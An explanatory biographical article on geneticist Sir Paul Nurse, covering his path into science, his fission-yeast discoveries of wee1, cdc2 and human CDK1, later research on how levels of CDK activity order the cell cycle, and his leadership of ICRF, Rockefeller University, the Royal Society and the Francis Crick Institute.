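# Sir Paul Nurse: cell-cycle research, scientific leadership and public views

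## Who is Paul Nurse, and how did he come to study cell division?

Sir Paul Nurse (born 1949) is a British geneticist and cell biologist. He found a gene in yeast that controls both when a cell copies its DNA and when it divides, and his laboratory later showed that human cells have a version of it. For this work he shared the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with the American geneticist Leland Hartwell and the British biochemist Tim Hunt. He has run scientific institutions for more than thirty years, and in December 2025 he became President of the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences, for the second time.

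His main posts were these:

- 1973–1980: postdoctoral researcher, briefly in Bern and then at the University of Edinburgh
- 1980–1984: University of Sussex, his first laboratory of his own
- 1984–1988: laboratory head at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund (ICRF), a charity with its own research institute in London
- 1988–1993: Professor of Microbiology, University of Oxford
- 1993–2002: ICRF again, as scientific director and from 1996 as Director General
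- 2002–2003: Cancer Research UK, the product of a merger between ICRF and another cancer charity
- 2003–2011: President of Rockefeller University, New York
- 2010–2015: President of the Royal Society
- 2011–2025: Director and Chief Executive of the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research institute in London
- since 1 December 2025: President of the Royal Society

Secondary accounts sometimes differ by a year. Some end Nurse's Edinburgh period in 1979, but in *Sir Paul Nurse*, his autobiographical essay for the Nobel Foundation, he writes that he was still wondering in 1980 whether to stay there. The dates for the Crick come from the Royal Society's official page on him, *Sir Paul Nurse OM CH FMedSci FRS*.

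### French, beer and fish eggs

Nurse nearly missed university because he failed an elementary French exam six times. In the 1960s, British universities required every applicant to have a basic qualification in a foreign language, whatever their subject. Nurse told Science in School, in *The importance of failure*, that every university he applied to had offered him a place on condition that he passed the exam.

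So at 17 he became a junior technician in a laboratory attached to the Guinness brewery in London, where he mixed the nutrient media that other people used to grow bacteria. According to Blue Skies Bench Space's *Divide and Rule*, a book chapter about his career, he noticed that everyone ordered the same media every day, so he made up a week's supply each Monday and asked his boss, Vic Knivett, for something else to do. Knivett gave him a research project on quicker ways to detect *Salmonella* under a fluorescence microscope.

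John Jinks, who headed the genetics department at the University of Birmingham, spotted Nurse's application, interviewed him at length and persuaded the university to overlook the missing French qualification. Nurse started a biology degree there in 1967. The university required him to study French in his first year, but Jinks seems to have found a way around that too. According to Blue Skies Bench Space, he made a deal with a member of the French faculty for a "semi-fictitious" course that Nurse could take and pass.

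Nurse arrived at university interested in ecology but lost that interest on a field course, collecting marine specimens in freezing weather. He moved towards developmental biology, the study of how a single fertilised egg turns into an organism with many kinds of cell. His zoology tutor, Jack Cohen, whom Nurse described as "always wrong in an interesting way", introduced him to the cell cycle, the sequence in which a cell grows, copies its DNA and divides in two.

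Nurse first studied cell division in a final-year project on the respiration of dividing fish eggs. He sealed eggs in a chamber and measured the oxygen around them. Their respiration seemed to rise and fall about every fifteen minutes, roughly the time the eggs took to divide, and the rhythm continued when he added various inhibitors. A week before the work was due, he ran the chamber without eggs as a routine control and got the same rhythm. For months he had been recording the thermostat on his apparatus switching on and off. He rescued his degree by presenting the project as a drama, from promising start to collapse, and concluded that one should run the controls as soon as a result begins to look interesting.

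### A doctorate on amino acids

Most developmental biologists at the time wanted to know how cells become different from one another, and looked for the answer in changes to the cell's genes and enzymes. Nurse thought such changes might be simpler to study in the cell cycle, since even a single-celled organism goes through them each time it divides. He wanted to work on plants eventually but worried that they grew too slowly for a three-year PhD, so he chose a fungus. In 1970 he joined Tony Sims at the University of East Anglia in Norwich. Sims was just starting to study how the yeast *Candida utilis* handles amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, during its cell cycle.

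Nurse's PhD work was dull and involved growing vats of yeast, spinning the cells down into pellets and measuring the amino acids he could extract. The prototype analyser he used shut off whenever the pressure in its columns rose too high, losing the sample and the data. Nurse (2020) recalled in *Fission yeast cell cycle mutants and the logic of eukaryotic cell cycle control* that he disabled the safety devices with rubber bungs, Blu Tack and adhesive tape, and then had to sit beside the machine for hours watching the pressure dial. The PhD yielded two papers, which had received five citations by the time of the Blue Skies Bench Space chapter, some forty years later.

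Nurse (2017), in *A Journey in Science*, credited Sims and a colleague, Andres Wiemken, with teaching him how to do controlled, reproducible experiments. He says he taught himself another lesson, that research is so slow and fails so often that the problem had better be worth solving, and "preferably it should have little to do with amino acid pools". At his lowest he thought of leaving the laboratory for the philosophy or sociology of science. He told the photographer Herlinde Koelbl, in *By destroying an idea, you actually make progress*, that he had even contacted the London School of Economics, where the philosopher Karl Popper was. Popper held that a scientist should state a clear hypothesis and then try to destroy it. Nurse read a couple of his books, found that they helped him plan experiments, and stayed in science.

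Nurse chose to study cell division because he reasoned ("rather grandly", he later admitted) that reproduction is a central property of life and that the reproduction of a single cell is its simplest form. He thought that understanding how a cell controls its division would therefore explain something about life in general. The subject also mattered to medicine, because cancer involves a failure of the controls on cell growth and division, but he hardly mentions this in the accounts he has given of his choice.

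The amino acid work was also more useful than he suggests. Cells build amino acids through chains of chemical reactions, and in some of these chains one or two steps limit the speed of the whole chain, so speeding up any other step doesn't increase the output. Nurse thought the cell cycle might work the same way. If only a few steps set its pace, altering one of them should make cells divide too early or too late, and whatever had been altered would be part of the control. But he had no practical way to find those steps, and measuring extracts from yeast pellets would not reveal them.

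### The cell cycle and Hartwell's mutants

Biologists divide the cell cycle into four phases. In G1, the first gap, the newly formed cell grows. In S, for synthesis, it copies its DNA. In G2, the second gap, it prepares to divide. In M, mitosis, it separates the two sets of copied chromosomes, after which it splits into two cells. The order matters because a cell that entered mitosis before it finished copying its DNA would leave at least one daughter cell with an incomplete set of genes.

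A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for one protein, and proteins perform most of a cell's functions. One kind of protein, an enzyme called a protein kinase, attaches phosphate groups to other proteins, which changes what they do and often switches them on or off. The gene that made Nurse famous, *cdc2*, carries the instructions for a protein kinase, although he did not know this until the 1980s.

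A mutant is a strain with an altered gene. To learn what a gene normally does, geneticists damage it and see what goes wrong in the mutant. Nurse and his long-standing colleague Jacky Hayles call the search for mutants "an exercise in pathology" in their article *Using genetics to understand biology*. Cell division is hard to investigate this way because a yeast strain that cannot divide leaves no descendants to study.

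Temperature-sensitive mutants avoid this problem. Some changes to a gene produce a protein that works at a lower temperature but fails at a higher one. The researcher grows the strain at the lower temperature, where it multiplies normally, then warms it to see what happens when the protein stops working.

Leland Hartwell had been collecting such mutants in budding yeast, the yeast used in baking and brewing, since the mid-1960s. He treated cells with a chemical that damages DNA, grew the survivors as colonies on duplicate plates, one cool and one warm, and kept the strains that grew only on the cool plate. He ended up with about a thousand mutants that could not form colonies at 36°C. Most of their defects were not specific to division, since a cell that cannot make protein, for example, will also stop dividing. Hartwell needed a way to find the few mutants whose cells could still grow but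 not divide.

Reid, Culotti and colleagues (2015) describe in *Forty-five years of cell-cycle genetics* how, on the evening of 30 November 1968, Hartwell and Brian Reid, then an undergraduate in his laboratory, were looking through time-lapse pictures for a different project when they realised that they could use buds to identify the mutants. Budding yeast divides by growing a bud that eventually separates as a new cell, so the bud's size shows roughly how far the cell has got through the cycle. An ordinary culture has buds of every size. In a mutant with a fault in the division cycle, the cells keep growing after warming but stop at the same stage of the cycle, so they all begin to look alike. Reid spent most of the following summer at a microscope in a heated room, screening hundreds of mutants at 37°C, and by September the laboratory had 150 candidates.

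The pictures also gave the timing of each gene's job. After the switch to the higher temperature, some cells stopped in the cycle they were in, while others finished it, divided, and stopped in the next one. The second group must already have passed the point at which they needed the gene. Hartwell, Culotti and Reid (1970), in *Genetic Control of the Cell-Division Cycle in Yeast, I. Detection of Mutants*, called this the execution point, and the stage at which the stalled cells collected the termination point. The two need not coincide. Their first three genes, *cdc-1*, *cdc-2* and *cdc-3* (for cell division cycle), all had execution points at about the time the bud appears. Cells with the first mutation stopped right there, with a tiny bud. Cells with the second carried on as far as mitosis before they stalled, which suggests that a later step depended on something they had failed to do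 earlier. Cells with the third could not separate from each other but went on budding and dividing their nuclei all the same. (Researchers numbered the genes separately in each species of yeast, so this *cdc-2* is not the *cdc2* of Nurse's later work.)

Nurse came across this research in 1972. "It completely blew my head off," he told Blue Skies Bench Space. His accounts of the moment differ slightly. In the Blue Skies version he was in the university library at night with a single paper; in his 2020 retrospective he was sitting beside the amino acid analyser with two, the second of which did not come out until 1973. Hartwell's screen gave Nurse his method. It could find genes without the researcher knowing anything in advance about the chemistry of division, which was then almost entirely unknown. But a screen for cells that get stuck will find any gene that division requires, and most of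 those genes may not control when division happens. Nurse would spend much of the 1970s trying to overcome this limitation.

### Bern and Edinburgh

Nurse did not want to move to the United States, which ruled out Hartwell's laboratory in Seattle. The British authority on the cell cycle was Murdoch Mitchison, Professor of Zoology at Edinburgh, whose book *The Biology of the Cell Cycle* (1971) Nurse had read as a student. Two of its ideas mattered later: that cells must somehow sense their own size, since they divide only when they have grown enough, and that some events in the cycle cannot begin until earlier ones have finished.

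Mitchison worked on fission yeast, *Schizosaccharomyces pombe*, a rod-shaped fungus only distantly related to budding yeast. It grows longer at its ends and then splits across the middle, so measuring a cell's length is enough to tell its position in the cycle, according to an obituary from Academia Europaea. In 2020 Nurse wrote that he chose the organism because splitting in two is more typical of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) than budding is. Judging by his Nobel essay, location seems to have mattered more, because he needed a laboratory in Britain and this was the yeast Mitchison had. I think both reasons can be true, but location probably came first.

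Nurse wrote to Mitchison and took the overnight train from Norwich to meet him. They talked for the whole day. The plan was to do genetics, but neither of them was a geneticist, so Mitchison proposed that Nurse first go to Bern to learn from Urs Leupold.

Leupold had founded the genetics of fission yeast more or less alone. In 1947 he chose a strain from French grape juice for his doctorate, and according to *Intraspecific Diversity of Fission Yeast Mitochondrial Genomes*, essentially all modern molecular work on the species has used that strain. Nurse spent about six months with him in 1973. Much of his training was in crossing strains, which meant mating two mutants, examining the offspring, and using the share of normal ones to work out whether the two faults lay in the same gene or in different genes. The work was slow and abstract, and it suited him. He remembers Leupold as a careful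 and inspiring teacher, some of whose wilder ideas were "barkingly mad".

Nurse then went to Edinburgh and stayed for six years. Once or twice a week Mitchison called him into his office to discuss that week's experiments and what might explain them, usually for several hours, with coffee and a good deal of pipe smoke. Nurse says that Mitchison never told him what to do. Mitchison also declined to be an author on the resulting papers, though heads of laboratories commonly are. Blue Skies Bench Space counts sixteen papers from Nurse's Edinburgh years, and Mitchison is not an author of any that Nurse produced there. Mitchison felt he had not contributed enough, which Nurse thought quite wrong. More than forty years after arriving in Edinburgh, Nurse was still unsure of Mitchison's reason. He thought Mitchison might have believed that an author should have done some of the experiments himself,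 or might simply have wanted to help his younger colleagues.

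## What did he find out about how cells decide to divide?

In Edinburgh, Nurse began, as Hartwell had, by looking for mutants that could grow but not divide. Fission yeast has no bud to watch, so he borrowed a method from work on the bacterium *E. coli*, whose cells grow longer when they cannot divide. He damaged cells and collected temperature-sensitive mutants as Hartwell had, then searched their colonies under a microscope for overlong cells. Only about one damaged cell in ten thousand produced the kind of mutant he wanted. After most of a year he had enough mutants to define some thirty genes, which he called *cdc* genes after Hartwell's. Cells could not divide without these genes, but he couldn't tell which of them, if any, controlled when cells divided.

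### Small cells

To speed up the search, Nurse tried spinning the damaged cells through a gradient to separate out the largest. This worked badly, because damaged DNA delays mitosis in many cells and makes them long even when their *cdc* genes are fine. He was close to giving up when he noticed a tiny colony of cells that were too short. Cells that small should not have been in that part of the gradient. Nurse wrote in 2017 that he didn't know how they had got there, but in *Fission yeast cell cycle mutants and the logic of eukaryotic cell cycle control* (2020) he suggested that they had clumped together. He called the mutant *wee*, the Scottish word for small, and described it in *Genetic control of cell size at cell division in yeast* (1975).

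A normal fission yeast cell is 12 to 15 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long, according to his Nobel lecture, *Cyclin Dependent Kinases and Cell Cycle Control* (2001). In steady conditions it always divides at about the same size. Wee cells grew at the normal rate but divided before they reached that size.

Nurse saw that this was the kind of mutant he needed. A stopped cell reveals only that the broken step was necessary. But if a mutant divides early, the mutation must have speeded up one of the few steps that set the pace, as in the chains of reactions that make amino acids. And if the cell is growing at its usual rate, dividing early means dividing small. (A wee culture doesn't multiply any faster in the long run. Each daughter cell starts out smaller but still has to double in size before it divides again.)

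By luck, the first wee mutant was temperature-sensitive, with cells that were nearly normal in size in the cool and small in the warm. Nurse and his Edinburgh colleague Peter Fantes realised that they could warm a culture and see which cells divided early. Cells already in G2 went into mitosis early, whereas they would have finished that cycle at the normal size if the gene acted in G1. Most researchers at the time expected the important control to be in G1. Fantes and Nurse later found that cells also have to reach a critical size before they copy their DNA, but in normal fission yeast the timing of the cycle depends on the wait before mitosis.

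### Fifty-one and one

Nurse wanted fifty wee mutants, to see how many genes could produce the effect. He found one or two a week, and crosses showed that they all had faults in the same gene, *wee1*. One Friday in November he found another, on a plate overrun by a fungus, and threw the plate away. After dinner he felt guilty, cycled back in the rain and dug it out of the rubbish. The mutant had a fault in a different gene, which he called *wee2*.

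Nurse remembers this as mutant number 48 out of a final total of fifty, but the papers give different numbers. *Mutants altered in the control co-ordinating cell division with cell growth* (Thuriaux, Nurse and Carter, 1978) already reported both genes from only 25 mutants. In the full analysis, *Regulatory genes controlling mitosis in the fission yeast Schizosaccharomyces pombe* (1980), Nurse and Pierre Thuriaux, a friend from Bern who had joined him in Edinburgh, reported 52 mutants, 51 in *wee1* and one in the other gene.

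Random damage breaks genes far more often than it improves them, so the 51 *wee1* mutations probably caused a loss of function. If losing *wee1* makes cells divide early, the normal gene must hold division back. Thuriaux also had more direct evidence that the mutations disabled the gene, because one of them was a false "stop" signal, which cuts a protein short and usually leaves it unable to work.

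The single exception looked like a rare change that made a protein more active. If so, the normal protein would promote division, and losing it should stop cells from dividing. Nurse might therefore already have the gene among his thirty *cdc* genes. He crossed the mutant with all of them and found that *wee2* lay very close to *cdc2*. Thuriaux pointed out that the two might merely be neighbours, and he and Nurse spent another year on mapping to show that they were the same gene. Nurse was lucky that the gene was among his thirty, since his laboratory's later survey of almost every fission yeast gene found 513 that the cell needs to complete its cycle.

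Cells without *cdc2* never entered mitosis, and cells with an overactive version entered it too soon. Together, the two kinds of mutant are good evidence that *cdc2* controls when cells enter mitosis, and much stronger evidence than either kind alone.

### A negative control that came out positive

Few other people were excited about G2. Nurse had two small children, a mortgage and a job that was about to end, so he decided to do some work on G1, which interested more people.

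Hartwell had shown that budding yeast commits itself to dividing at a point in G1 that he called "start". A cell can mate instead of dividing only before start. Nurse and Yvonne Bissett therefore blocked fission yeast mutants at different points in the cell cycle and tested whether they could still mate. Most could not, but mutants in a gene called *cdc10* mated well, so that gene acted before start. As a negative control they used *cdc2* mutants, which were known to stop in G2, well after start.

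Between 20 and 25 per cent of the *cdc2* cells mated. Nurse blamed the temperature of the water bath, checked it, and got 25 per cent again. He bought a bigger thermometer and stopped doing experiments for a month, but when he went back he still got 25 per cent. He worried that the unexpected result would ruin the paper and his chances of a job, and he admits he thought about leaving it out.

Eventually he realized that the result might be right. If cells needed *cdc2* twice, once before copying their DNA and again before mitosis, then warming a mixed culture would trap each cell at whichever point it came to first. G1 is short in fission yeast, so most cells would stop in G2 and only a minority in G1, where they could still mate. To test this, he collected all the cells in G1 and then released them with *cdc2* switched off. They all stayed in G1 and mated efficiently.

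The more surprising of his two early results was that one gene, *cdc2*, controls both the copying of DNA and the separation of chromosomes. These are very different chemical processes, and there was no obvious reason for them to share a control gene. After he published the finding with Bissett in 1981, *cdc2* became his main subject.

### The gene in a tube

At this stage Nurse knew *cdc2* only as a position on a genetic map, deduced from crosses. To find out what the gene did, he had to isolate its DNA, but nobody had yet developed the methods for fission yeast. At Sussex he put the cell cycle aside to work on them with David Beach, a researcher from the next laboratory who knew how to clone genes. The plan was to remove the yeast cells' walls, bathe the cells in DNA, and let the walls regrow in soft agar. In the first attempt Nurse used the wrong agar, which began to set in the tubes, so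 he shook the lumps out onto plates and flattened them with a lid. Three days later, colonies that had taken up the DNA were growing on the plates.

They could now clone a gene by finding DNA that rescued a mutant. They took a *cdc2* mutant, gave its cells random fragments of normal yeast DNA, warmed them, and looked for any that could divide. A cell that recovered should be carrying a working copy of the missing gene. The first set of fragments yielded *suc1*, a different gene that could compensate for the fault, and the second yielded *cdc2*.

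Then they tried fragments from budding yeast, and one rescued the mutant too. Researchers had cloned only four of budding yeast's *cdc* genes. The American geneticist Steve Reed sent all four to Sussex before publishing them, and the fragment matched one of them, *CDC28*, the gene Hartwell had linked to start. Beach, Durkacz and Nurse reported the match in 1982 and speculated that mammals might have something similar.

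Biologists thought that *CDC28* acted only in G1. Nurse proposed that it also acted before mitosis, and that they had missed this because budding yeast starts preparing for mitosis so early that the two points nearly coincide.

### A phosphate on one tyrosine

The DNA sequence of *cdc2* resembled that of *src*, a cancer gene thought to encode a protein kinase. At ICRF, Viesturs Simanis tested whether *cdc2* encoded one too. He made the protein in bacteria, injected it into rabbits to obtain antibodies, and used these to extract Cdc2 from yeast. The extracted protein attached phosphate to casein, a milk protein unrelated to cell division but the best test material he could find. When he repeated the test with extract from a temperature-sensitive *cdc2* mutant, the kinase activity was also temperature-sensitive, which showed that it came from Cdc2 and not from something stuck to it. Reed's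 laboratory had already shown that *CDC28* encodes a kinase. Sergio Moreno, another of Nurse's postdocs, then found that Cdc2's activity rises and falls during the cycle and peaks at the onset of mitosis.

Paul Russell cloned the genes that control Cdc2. *wee1* encodes another kinase, which restrains Cdc2, and *cdc25* works against *wee1*. Kathy Gould found that this control works through a phosphate. When Cdc2 is inactive in G2, it carries a phosphate on the amino acid tyrosine 15, close to where the enzyme binds its fuel, ATP. When she replaced that tyrosine with phenylalanine, which cannot carry a phosphate, the cells went into mitosis too early, like wee mutants.

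Wee1 inhibits Cdc2 by adding a phosphate to its tyrosine 15, and Cdc25 removes that phosphate, as Parker, Walter and colleagues (1993) set out in *Phosphorylation and inactivation of the mitotic inhibitor Wee1*. Some summaries wrongly say that Cdc2 adds or removes the phosphates that control it. Cdc2 is itself a kinase, but it adds phosphates to the many other proteins that carry out DNA copying and mitosis.

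### Looking for the human gene

Nurse's senior colleagues at ICRF kept asking whether human cells worked the same way. He was reluctant to assign anyone a project so likely to fail until a new postdoc, Melanie Lee, asked for a difficult one. She first looked for human DNA that resembled *cdc2*. She found kinases, but humans have about 500 of them and she couldn't tell which was the right one.

So she turned to rescue, a method that selects a gene by what it can do. She put a library of human DNA copies into the defective yeast and warmed the yeast. She went through many dishes before one clone grew.

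The yeast might have grown because it was a contaminant, because its own *cdc2* had mutated back to normal, or because a stray piece of yeast DNA had got into the library. Lee spent about a month ruling these out, while Nurse dreaded coming to work. The human gene could still have been unrelated to *cdc2* and just happened to compensate for the defect, as *suc1* had. When Lee sequenced it, she found that 63 per cent of the amino acids in its protein were identical to those in the yeast protein, and that the two proteins differed in length by only one amino acid. The yeast and human lineages separated between 1 and 1.5 billion years ago.

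Lee and Nurse published the result in 1987. It proves that a human protein can replace Cdc2 in a yeast cell, though not that it has the same role in a human cell. Together with the sequence, the result makes common descent hard to doubt. Lee and Nurse suggested that the protein might act both in G1 and before mitosis, as in yeast. Animal cells, however, normally use a different kinase from the same family to start copying DNA. The human protein, now called CDK1, mainly controls mitosis.

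### Frog eggs, cyclin and the prize

Biochemists who worked on eggs found evidence that CDK1 starts mitosis in animals. In 1971 Yoshio Masui identified a substance in frog eggs that makes immature eggs mature, which involves entering M phase. He called it maturation promoting factor, or MPF. Its composition was unknown until 1988, when Fred Lohka and Jim Maller purified it and found two proteins. One was about the size of Cdc2, and antibodies made in Nurse's laboratory bound to it, identifying it as the frog version.

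The other partner was a cyclin. Tim Hunt had discovered cyclin in sea urchin eggs, where it builds up and then disappears at each division, and had proposed that it regulated the early divisions of the embryo. In fission yeast, the gene *cdc13* also encodes a cyclin, which Cdc2 needs to work as a kinase. Cdc2 is therefore called a cyclin-dependent kinase (CDK). Work with Marcel Dorée's group in Montpellier showed the same pairing in starfish, where MPF consists of one Cdc2 molecule and one cyclin.

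The geneticists had found a gene that pushed yeast into mitosis, and the biochemists had found a substance that pushed eggs into M phase. Both groups had found the same enzyme. In Maher's report *Cell Cycle Control Giants Win Nobel*, the geneticist Ira Herskowitz said the 2001 prize recognized "the confluence of two different approaches".

Hartwell, Hunt and Nurse each received a third of the prize, "for their discoveries of key regulators of the cell cycle". Hartwell won his share for the *cdc* genes, including the one for start, and for the idea of checkpoints, by which a cell delays one step until it has finished an earlier one. Hunt won his for cyclin. The Nobel Foundation's page on Nurse credits him with showing that one gene plays a decisive role in several phases of the cycle, and adds that in 1987 "he identified a corresponding human gene". Lee did that experiment, as Nurse said in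 his Nobel lecture, where he named the person behind almost every result and even credited the photographs.

### What it has meant for cancer

Cancer cells divide when they shouldn't, so they must activate their CDKs at the wrong time. CDKs are therefore essential to understanding cancer, but this doesn't mean that CDK1 is the cause, and healthy cells need CDKs too.

The most direct link to Nurse's own mutants is through *wee1*. When DNA is damaged, a cell normally keeps the phosphate on CDK1, which delays mitosis until the cell has repaired the damage. Many tumours have lost another safeguard, a protein called p53, and depend heavily on this delay. A drug that blocks the human WEE1 protein should push such cells into mitosis with broken DNA, especially if the patient is also receiving DNA-damaging treatment. Merck developed such a drug, which was in several clinical trials when Nurse wrote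 about it in 2017. He said only that there was hope it might provide new treatments.

### Which CDK, or how much?

One enzyme, CDK, starts both DNA copying and mitosis, so something has to make it start them in the right order. The textbook explanation is that CDK binds to different cyclins in turn. Most organisms have several cyclins, which appear at different stages, and each could direct CDK to a different set of proteins. In 1996 Bodo Stern and Nurse proposed that the amount of CDK activity might matter more, with a low level starting DNA copying and a high level starting mitosis.

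Their idea also explained why cells copy their DNA only once per cycle. A cell can prepare its DNA for copying only when CDK activity is absent, but it needs some activity to begin copying. That activity lasts until the end of mitosis, so the cell can't prepare its DNA for another round before then. When Jacky Hayles removed the cyclin Cdc13 from fission yeast, the cells copied their DNA repeatedly without dividing.

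Damien Coudreuse and Nurse put the idea to a stringent test in 2010, as Touati (2026) describes in *Decoding Cdk1 control*. They fused Cdc2 to Cdc13 so that Cdc2 couldn't pair with another cyclin, then deleted the separate copies of both, along with the other main cell-cycle cyclins. The yeast still copied its DNA and divided in the right order. The researchers also made the fused kinase sensitive to a drug. A low dose (500 nanomolar) stopped cells only before mitosis, while ten times as much also stopped them in G1. Mitosis evidently needed more kinase activity than DNA copying did.

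Swaffer, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *CDK Substrate Phosphorylation and Ordering the Cell Cycle*, studied the proteins that CDK acts on. In 2001 Nurse had called it "an embarrassment" that researchers knew so few of them. Swaffer and colleagues used an inhibitor to switch CDK off in living cells and found 275 sites that lost their phosphate immediately. They then estimated CDK activity from how quickly phosphates returned. Taking mitosis as 100 per cent, activity was 1.7 per cent in G1, 7.3 per cent in S phase and 36 per cent in G2. Sites that gained their phosphate early in the cycle, many of them on proteins for copying DNA, needed much less activity than late ones. Halving phosphorylation took 3.7 micromolar of the inhibitor at the typical early site, but only 0.2 micromolar at the typical late one.

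They could also change the order of events in the cycle. When they raised CDK activity in G1 cells straight to its full level, the cells began copying DNA and entered mitosis at the same time. When they switched CDK off in G2 and restored only some of its activity, the cells copied their DNA a second time. These experiments are the best evidence that the level of CDK activity causes the order of events and doesn't just rise as the cycle proceeds.

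Most of this work used the stripped-down yeast, which shows what one cyclin can do but not what the others do in a normal cell. Swaffer and colleagues therefore compared normal cells with cells lacking the three extra cyclins. The extra cyclins made one group of sites gain phosphates noticeably earlier, so specificity did play some part.

Basu, Greenwood and colleagues (2022), in *Core control principles of the eukaryotic cell cycle*, asked whether the S-phase cyclin could run mitosis. They switched off the cell's own CDK and supplied CDK1 fused to either the S-phase cyclin or the mitotic one. Of 276 phosphorylation sites, 65 per cent responded equally to both versions, 22 per cent responded more to the S-phase version and 13 per cent more to the mitotic one. Cells with only the S-phase version began mitosis but couldn't build the spindle that separates the chromosomes. The obstacle was PP1,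 an enzyme that removes phosphates and sits at the centrosome, where the spindle forms. When the researchers kept PP1 away from the centrosome, these cells completed mitosis on time.

Nurse and his colleagues call the system a hybrid that depends mostly on quantity, with some specificity. That seems fair for fission yeast, but a normal cell has PP1 at its centrosome, and with PP1 there, the small difference between cyclins determines whether mitosis succeeds.

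The case for specificity is stronger in budding yeast. In 2005 Mart Loog and David Morgan found fourteen proteins that the S-phase cyclin's CDK targeted specifically, mostly because the proteins have a docking site that fits the cyclin. Pirincci Ercan and colleagues later tried to run the cycle on the yeast's main mitotic cyclin. It could replace the S-phase cyclins, but DNA copying started late and mitosis became less orderly. They could not do without a G1 cyclin called Cln2, and when they shut it off the cells failed to bud. Touati concludes that quantity alone cannot run an orderly cycle in this species. Basu and colleagues cite the same work in support of their hybrid, since one mitotic cyclin drove both S phase and mitosis, with a delay. The two readings differ mainly over how much a late and untidy cycle should count against the idea.

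Recent work has complicated the picture of a single rising level of CDK activity. In *Spatiotemporal orchestration of mitosis by cyclin-dependent kinase* (2024), Kapadia and Nurse measured CDK activity separately in the nucleus and the rest of the cell. It switches on first in the nucleus, which sets the time of mitosis, and the signal then spreads outwards through the centrosome. When they kept the cyclin and its CDK away from the centrosome, the nucleus entered mitosis while the rest of the cell stayed in a G2-like state. Zeisner and colleagues, in *Phosphatase specificity influences phosphorylation timing of CDK substrates during the cell cycle* (2025), found that mitosis has several thresholds of CDK activity, because different phosphate-removing enzymes counteract CDK's effect on different groups of proteins. CDK acts on hundreds of proteins as a cell enters mitosis, and biologists still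 don't know which of them the cell needs to enter it.

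## How has he run scientific institutions, and with what results?

In 1993 Nurse left Oxford to direct research at ICRF. Over the next thirty-two years he ran a series of large institutions, sometimes two at once, and kept a yeast laboratory going throughout.

### ICRF, Rockefeller and the Royal Society

ICRF competed for public donations with another large charity, the Cancer Research Campaign, which had the same purpose. The two merged in February 2002 to form Cancer Research UK. Nurse deserves some of the credit for the merger but not much for what the new charity did afterwards, because he led it only until 2003. The merger mattered to him later because Cancer Research UK took over ICRF's London laboratories and eventually made them part of the Crick.

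Rockefeller University in New York is a small private university devoted mostly to biomedical research. As its president, Nurse wanted a steady supply of new researchers. He said in Times Higher Education's *The Francis Crick Institute* (2015) that this had let the university "find areas that are moving before the rest of the world has noticed them". That is his own assessment, and Rockefeller had organised itself around independent laboratories long before he arrived. He also held breakfasts at 7.30 every month or two, where Rockefeller scientists met Wall Street investors. He described these to peers in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Life Sciences and the Industrial Strategy* (2017) and said London needed more of the same. (Was it now his mission to change British venture capital, one peer asked. "It will be when we have the air conditioning working," said Nurse,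 whose new building had been open for a year.)

During Nurse's first term as President, the Royal Society published substantial reports on world population, open research data and school science, but other people chaired the groups that wrote them. His most awkward moment came in 2014, when only two of the 43 University Research Fellowships the Society awarded to early-career scientists went to women. He ordered an investigation.

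### How the Crick came about

Nurse has shaped the Crick more than any other institution he has led. It grew out of a plan by the Medical Research Council (MRC), which distributes public money for medical research, to move its ageing National Institute for Medical Research out of Mill Hill, in north London. Nurse sat on the task force that considered the options. In 2005 the MRC announced a move to University College London (UCL), but by the following year costs were rising fast, people inside the institute were fighting the plan, and the MRC's chief executive admitted that the move might not happen.

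A larger plan replaced it, under which the institute would merge with Cancer Research UK's London laboratories in a new building on government land next to St Pancras station. The prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced the plan in December 2007, and Nurse led the scientific planning from New York. Times Higher Education called the resulting institute, the Crick, his "brainchild". That seems to give him too much credit for the merger, but about the right amount for how the Crick works.

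Six partners contributed £700 million to the Francis Crick Institute, which is also the usual estimate of its total cost. The MRC gave £300 million, Cancer Research UK £160 million, the Wellcome Trust (a medical research charity) £120 million, and UCL, Imperial College London and King's College London £40 million each. Scientists moved in during the late summer of 2016, and the Queen opened the building in November. Grove (2016) recounts in *Francis Crick Institute* that Nurse had been in his office for two weeks when he showed a reporter round his laboratory and boasted that it was the messiest part of the building.

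### Gentle anarchy

The Crick has no departments. Nurse thinks a department tends to acquire a "baron" who appoints people like himself, and that it does well for a while and then "gets a bit ossified". In 2013 he and his colleagues Richard Treisman and Jim Smith published their alternative, "Building better institutions", in *Science*. According to *Three UK science leaders introduce a new institution and approach* (Corneliussen, 2013), researchers would form their own interest groups around questions or techniques, and the institute would put unlike groups side by side and encourage them to mix. Nurse called this "gentle anarchy". The MRC's Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge also designed its building to make scientists bump into one another, but it still has four divisions, each with a head.

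The architects designed the building to encourage researchers from different fields to mix. Most laboratories have glass walls, walkways cross a central atrium, and each floor has a major piece of equipment in the corner to bring them together. The local council wanted no canteen in the building, so that staff would spend money in nearby shops. *Inner city life* (Rickett, 2014) reports that this was unacceptable to the planners, who thought researchers had to eat together.

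Scientists choose their own research within broad questions that the institute sets. Nurse explained why to the Lords committee, using a paperclip to represent the starting point and a glass of water to represent the goal. A scientist starts with a hypothesis, the first experiment refutes it, and the next one leads in another direction. Discovery normally works this way, he argued, but it is a poor way to reach a chosen goal, and fixing the goal too early leaves the scientist lost and wastes money. He therefore wanted research to get much closer to an application before anyone tried to "translate" it into a treatment, and he wanted people from industry near enough to recognise a useful result.

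Some people thought even this was too medical. The biology blog Sandwalk (2013) expressed disappointment that Nurse had chosen translational research instead of making an institute named after Francis Crick a home for theoretical biologists. The Crick does study disease, but "translational" doesn't describe it well, because much of its work is basic biology, including Nurse's own work on yeast.

Sharing expensive equipment is probably one of the more useful parts of the Francis Crick Institute's design, because a new group leader can use instruments that no small laboratory could buy or keep up to date. The institute's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025) lists 20 core facilities, for work such as microscopy and protein analysis, with more than 360 specialist staff. The facilities cost £45.4 million in 2024/25 and served about 1,100 scientists.

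### Is there any evidence that it works?

Kieron Flanagan, who studies science policy at the University of Manchester, accepted that many small groups produce more than a few large ones. But he said there was no evidence for or against the idea that putting a huge number of them in one building leads to useful chance encounters. He placed the Crick model "somewhere between fashion and folk wisdom". Julia Lane of New York University objected that scientists don't apply the scientific method to their own activities, and said the Crick could test its model in many ways if it wanted to.

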